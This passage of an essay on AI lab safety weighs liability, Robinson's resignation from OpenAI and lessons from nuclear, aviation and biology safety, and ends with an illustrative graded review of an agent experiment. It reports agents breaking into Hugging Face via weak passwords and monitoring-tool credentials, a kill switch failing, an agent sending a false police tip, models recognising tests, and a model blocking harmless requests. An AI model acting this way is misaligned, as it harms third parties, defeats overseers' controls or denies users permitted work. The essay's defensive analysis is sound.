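It could be harder to show a loss that the law compensates. California courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses in negligence cases, as they did for businesses near the Aliso Canyon gas leak. Hugging Face has a better case than those businesses, because the agents entered its own systems. A lab might still argue that copied data and weeks of staff time are not damage to property.

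A lab could also argue that the victim was partly at fault, for instance for using the weak passwords that Anthropic's models exploited. If a company lost $1 million and a California court found it 20% responsible, it would receive $800,000.

Damages can only deter a lab up to the amount it can pay. Irreplaceable Education Fund et al. quote a November filing for investors in which Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Compensation can work well for a break-in that costs a few million dollars, but after a disaster too large to insure, most of the victims would go unpaid even if a court found the lab fully liable.

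## Should AI labs be run like nuclear plants and airports?

AI labs could adopt several safety practices from nuclear power, aviation and biology without waiting for new science. These practices could make it less likely that a single mistake in a lab harms a third party, but they would not make a model itself safe, because none of these fields has had to control software that looks for ways around its controls.

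David Robinson argued that AI labs should copy other industries when he resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years. The Atlantic published his essay, *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*, on 3 October 2026. Robinson had led the drafting of the company's current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports on 12 frontier launches.

### Robinson's case against trial and error

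Robinson objects to iterative deployment, OpenAI's name for releasing systems, finding problems in use and then improving safeguards. "The time for trial and error is over," he wrote, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. A company that waits for problems before fixing them will sometimes fail, and he argues that the failures will do more harm as models become more capable. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that his examples included the attack on Hugging Face and a later incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent.

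If he is right, a lab can become more dangerous even as it becomes more careful. For example, if it halves the chance of a serious failure at each launch but the average failure does three times as much harm, the expected harm per launch rises by 50%.

Robinson wants labs to use the safety expertise of other fields. He also wants new science to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is watching, and he wants it before anyone builds much more capable systems. In a passage that thezvi quotes, he says that as far as he knows, he never met a colleague at OpenAI who had experience making aircraft fly safely or keeping reactors from melting down. This is one man's recollection, but few employees had been at OpenAI longer.

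Drudge Retort's *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* quotes the departing employee as asking for "something much closer to perfection the first time". No industry achieves perfection, and he expects people to keep making mistakes. His practical proposal is to have enough redundancy and planning that one mistake does not lead to disaster.

OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. According to Mint, the company also said it was working more with outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring. But most of its pauses followed an incident, which is what Robinson had criticized.

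OpenAI had already accepted part of Robinson's argument. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published five days before his essay, the company wrote that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case like those used in other safety-critical industries, meaning a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about a system's risks. OpenAI called this an aspiration and said that safety cases would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power because each new level of capability brings new complexity. Robinson and OpenAI therefore disagree mainly about how many more capable models a lab may build before it meets that standard.

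Joshua Achiam, a former head of mission alignment at OpenAI, called the core of Robinson's criticism "substantial and correct". (thezvi calls him an OpenAI employee, but Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* had reported his departure in August.) Achiam agreed only in part, because he thinks the old practices worked for the models of 2025 but are no longer sufficient. Robinson also describes the need as new. thezvi disagrees with both, and adds that even the culture Robinson wants would be inadequate for an AI much more intelligent than people.

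The earlier record only partly supports Achiam. Microsoft's Bing test in India and the sycophantic ChatGPT update both got past the people who were supposed to catch such problems. The old practices were probably tolerable mainly because the models could do less damage.

### Did iterative deployment teach labs to be careful?

Miles Brundage, a former policy lead at OpenAI who co-wrote its report on the staged release of GPT-2, said after reading the essay that he regretted helping to spread the idea of iterative deployment. He wrote that it may have made sense briefly, in the days of GPT-3, but no longer does now that people have linked many deaths to AI and the risks are growing. An OpenAI employee who writes as "roon" told him not to regret it, arguing that if labs have now learned that scaling much further is too dangerous, they learned it through iterative deployment.

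Brundage then narrowed his complaint to companies shipping products with flaws they already know about, because this speeds up shipping but not learning. He still thinks companies should learn from experience what they cannot learn in any other way. He also said that people mean very different things by the term, and that he should have foreseen that some would treat it as a licence for sloppiness.

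Fortune (2025) noted that an OpenAI post about its approach to safety did not mention staged release. In the article, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public" and said that no other industry would be allowed to do the same. His claim about other industries is too strong, given Facebook's experiment on its users' news feeds, but the comparison is fair for aviation or medicine.

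The attack on Hugging Face is a poor example for roon's side. OpenAI learned a lot from it, but it happened during an evaluation, not after deployment. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 is a better example, because the company probably couldn't have found out which harmless requests it was blocking without ordinary users.

Before each release, a lab could write down what it expects to learn that a smaller trial would not reveal, and which known faults it is leaving in. If it expects to learn nothing more and is leaving in many known faults, the release isn't really an experiment.

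### Layers of protection in nuclear power

Nuclear engineers assume that any single safeguard can fail, so they put several between the fuel and the public. In most reactors the fuel is a ceramic that traps much of the radioactive material. Sealed metal tubes hold the fuel, a steel vessel holds the tubes and the cooling water, and a thick containment building surrounds the vessel. Emergency pumps and generators have backups, and local authorities have evacuation plans in case everything else fails.

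At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, a valve stuck open, the operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the reactor core melted. The containment building kept nearly all the radioactive material inside. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimates that people in the area received, on average, a smaller radiation dose than from a chest X-ray.

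Layered protection failed at Fukushima in Japan in 2011 because one event disabled several layers at once. An earthquake cut off the outside power supply, and the tsunami that followed flooded most of the backup generators and electrical equipment. Three reactors melted down. Two others stayed safe with the help of a single surviving air-cooled generator.

Independence matters more than the number of safety layers. If three layers each fail independently in one of every 100 emergencies, all three will fail together in one of every million. But if all three are in the same basement, and one emergency in 1,000 is a flood that disables them, they will fail together in about one emergency in 1,000. Adding a fourth layer in that basement would hardly improve the rate.

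The nuclear industry's record is good but not perfect. At least five large power reactors have suffered severe core damage in roughly 20,000 reactor-years, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years. Regulators commonly aim for less than one per 10,000. The sample is tiny, though, and three of the five were damaged in the same accident at Fukushima.

OpenAI's test environment in July lacked this kind of depth, because no monitor was watching when isolation failed. The layers were not fully independent either. An intruder who gets through one layer should not gain access to the next, but the agents found credentials for the security monitoring tool.

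### Confidential reports in aviation

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low the air traffic controller had cleared them to fly. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

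The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 so that such warnings would spread. Pilots, controllers and mechanics use it to report mistakes and near misses. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for the system, but NASA runs it, because pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA removes the names before sharing what it learns. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents.

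People have sent in about two million reports, so they evidently trust the system. Flying has become much safer since the 1970s, but aircraft, training and collision warnings have also improved, so it is harder to say how many lives the system has saved. Voluntary reports also cannot show how often a problem occurs, because nobody knows how many people did not report it.

Reports help prevent accidents only if someone acts on them. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators then found that airliners and helicopters had come close to each other around that airport 15,214 times in a little over three years. Pilots had reported some of the encounters, but the FAA had left the helicopter route open.

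AI labs have no equivalent. Even within OpenAI, the early warnings seem not to have reached the leaders who handled the July outage. A neutral body could collect such observations from every lab and warn the others, with protection for staff who report honest mistakes.

Anonymity would be harder to provide than in aviation. Thousands of pilots could have written a report about a runway, but only a few teams in the world could have written one about a thousand agents in a hacking evaluation. The body would sometimes have to leave out details, or wait to publish until several labs had reported the same fault.

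### Graded experiments in biology

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another. Some worried that they might create a dangerous microbe, and in 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how to resume. They agreed that most of the work could go ahead if the precautions matched the estimated hazard, but that some experiments were too dangerous to do for the time being.

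The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned these ideas into guidelines in 1976. Institutions that receive its money for such work need an institutional biosafety committee with at least five members, two of them from outside the institution. Many low-risk experiments are exempt. Researchers can start some others as soon as they notify the committee. Riskier experiments need the committee's approval first, and a few, such as giving a microbe resistance to a drug that doctors need to treat it, also need approval from NIH itself.

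The experiments that worried the scientists at Asilomar have caused no known epidemic. The precautions may be why, but the experiments also turned out to be less dangerous than people had feared, and NIH relaxed the rules within a few years. Starting with strict rules was an advantage, because a lab can relax them as evidence accumulates, while a lab with loose rules may get its evidence from an accident.

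The committees have serious weaknesses. Most members work for the institution whose research they review. In 2004 the Sunshine Project, a watchdog group, asked hundreds of committees for their minutes and reported that many could not provide proper records and that some seemed never to meet. In 2006 a researcher at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, in the laboratory. The university did not tell federal authorities for about a year and later paid a $1 million penalty.

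A company that takes no NIH money for this kind of research can generally ignore the guidelines, much as it can avoid an institutional review board. The same gap would matter more in AI, because the companies that run the riskiest experiments fund the work themselves.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Nuclear engineers can estimate how often a reactor's pumps break or its valves stick, and combine these figures to find the most likely routes to a meltdown. Nobody can do the same for an AI model. Robinson accepts this, and told the journalist Ezra Klein that alignment is a science problem rather than an engineering one because people do not yet know how to do it. An experienced reactor engineer could therefore help a lab contain a model but not align it.

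That is an argument for more containment, since a containment building can work even when the operators misunderstand the accident inside it, as they did at Three Mile Island. However, an AI agent, unlike steam, may search for the weakest part of a barrier. Tests of how often a barrier fails by chance will underestimate how often it fails against an agent that keeps trying.

Models also change faster than reactors. A plant can run for 40 years on much the same design, so experience with it stays relevant. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, thezvi warns that precautions can stop working, or stop matching the threat, when capabilities change abruptly with a new model. That happened to AISI, whose tests stayed on the open internet as the models improved. An approval for one model should therefore expire when a team switches to a more capable one.

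Nuclear-style review can also be slow. The US regulator took about three and a half years to complete its technical review of a small reactor designed by NuScale. If a review of that length had begun when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it would have ended around August 2026. Much of the delayed work would be safety research, because labs have to test models to find dangerous abilities. A team that waits months for permission may run fewer tests and miss something important.

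Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposes an industry-wide slowdown. He said that if the experiments have become unsafe, "we have to shut the labs down". But he called the Anthropic chief executive's concerns a "distraction" and pointed to the civil and criminal liability that companies already face. Liability is a weak substitute for review in advance, because criminal law has gaps and a lab can pay only so much.

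Robinson thinks the comparison with nuclear power understates the danger, because an irreversible loss of control over AI would do much more harm than any single meltdown. Yet the known harm from AI experiments has so far been much smaller than the harm from Chernobyl. Reactor-level precautions would be excessive for most lab work and might be insufficient for the most dangerous experiments, so grading experiments by risk may be the most useful idea to borrow.

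Safety culture is the hardest part to copy. Kroll and colleagues argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that a company cannot install it like a component. A company can also lose it while still employing plenty of people who know how to make aircraft fly safely, as Boeing did. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, and in 2024 an expert panel appointed by the FAA still found a disconnect between Boeing's senior managers and other staff over safety culture.

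Hiring such people will achieve little if they cannot delay anything. Robinson said he should have stayed and fought for a change in thinking at OpenAI, but that the pace of work made this almost impossible. A lab can at least decide quickly who may stop a test and when they must. Those rules make it easier for a worried employee to act, although they do not amount to a safety culture.

### A graded review of one experiment

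The following review is an illustration. No lab is known to use it, and its levels, deadlines and numbers are invented.

Suppose a lab wants to test how well an agent carries out everyday tasks on 1,000 randomly chosen web pages, much as Anthropic did in the test where an agent sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. A review committee that includes people from outside the company would first grade the experiment by the harm the agent could do to other people.

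| Level | What the agent can do | Who approves | Who or what monitors | Notice to owners beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Use copies of websites on a closed network | Nobody, but the team registers the test | Automatic records | None |
| 1 | Read live public pages | Team leader, who notifies the committee | A program that limits traffic and blocks submissions | A contact address with every request |
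| 2 | Fill in forms, post or open accounts on live sites | The committee, before the test | The same program and a person on duty | Written permission |
| 3 | Try to break into live systems | The committee and an outside body | The same, with staff from outside the project | Written permission and an open phone line |

The grade depends on what the agent can do, not on what its instructions allow. If the model is good at hacking, the committee moves the test up a level, even when the task is only to read pages.

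The team's first plan is at level 2, because the agent could submit forms. The team would need permission from the owners of 1,000 random pages, which is hardly practical. The committee suggests splitting the experiment. About 900 of the tasks only involve reading and can run on live pages at level 1. Of the 100 that involve forms, the team runs 80 on copies and 20 on websites whose owners have agreed. The live tests exclude police, court, hospital and emergency sites.

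The team rehearses on the copies before it runs the agent on live pages. If the agent wrongly submitted a form once in 200 runs, a live trial of 50 runs would have a 22% chance of revealing the fault, while 600 rehearsals would have a 95% chance. Doing those 600 runs on live pages would send about three false forms to real people.

Rehearsals are not conclusive, because the model may recognise them as tests. Robinson raises the same problem, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-OpenAI engineer says AI needs layers of safety, like nuclear plants*. The team therefore begins the live part with 50 pages and reads every record before continuing. The program that blocks submissions runs on a separate machine with its own passwords, so an agent that takes over its own computer does not also control that program.

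The committee sets the stop rule before the first run. A run ends automatically if the agent submits anything to a site not on the list, uses a password the team did not give it, or continues for more than a minute without a signal from the monitor. The person on duty can also stop the test without giving a reason. Only the committee can approve a restart, after reading an explanation of the cause and every earlier alert from similar tests. Under this rule, whoever approved OpenAI's restart on 7 July would have seen the warnings from May and June.

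Staff search the records at the end of each day. If the agent has done something to an unlisted site, the lab tells the site's owner within 24 hours of finding out, even if it believes there was no harm. The message describes what the agent did, what data it took and what the owner should check. The owner will know within about two days, unless the search misses something. The lab also sends a confidential report to a neutral body, so that other labs can look for the same fault.

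The review might take a few minutes at level 0 and a week at level 2. It would also make the lab's tests somewhat less realistic, because website owners who agree to a test are not a random sample, and an agent that does well on their forms may do worse on other people's.
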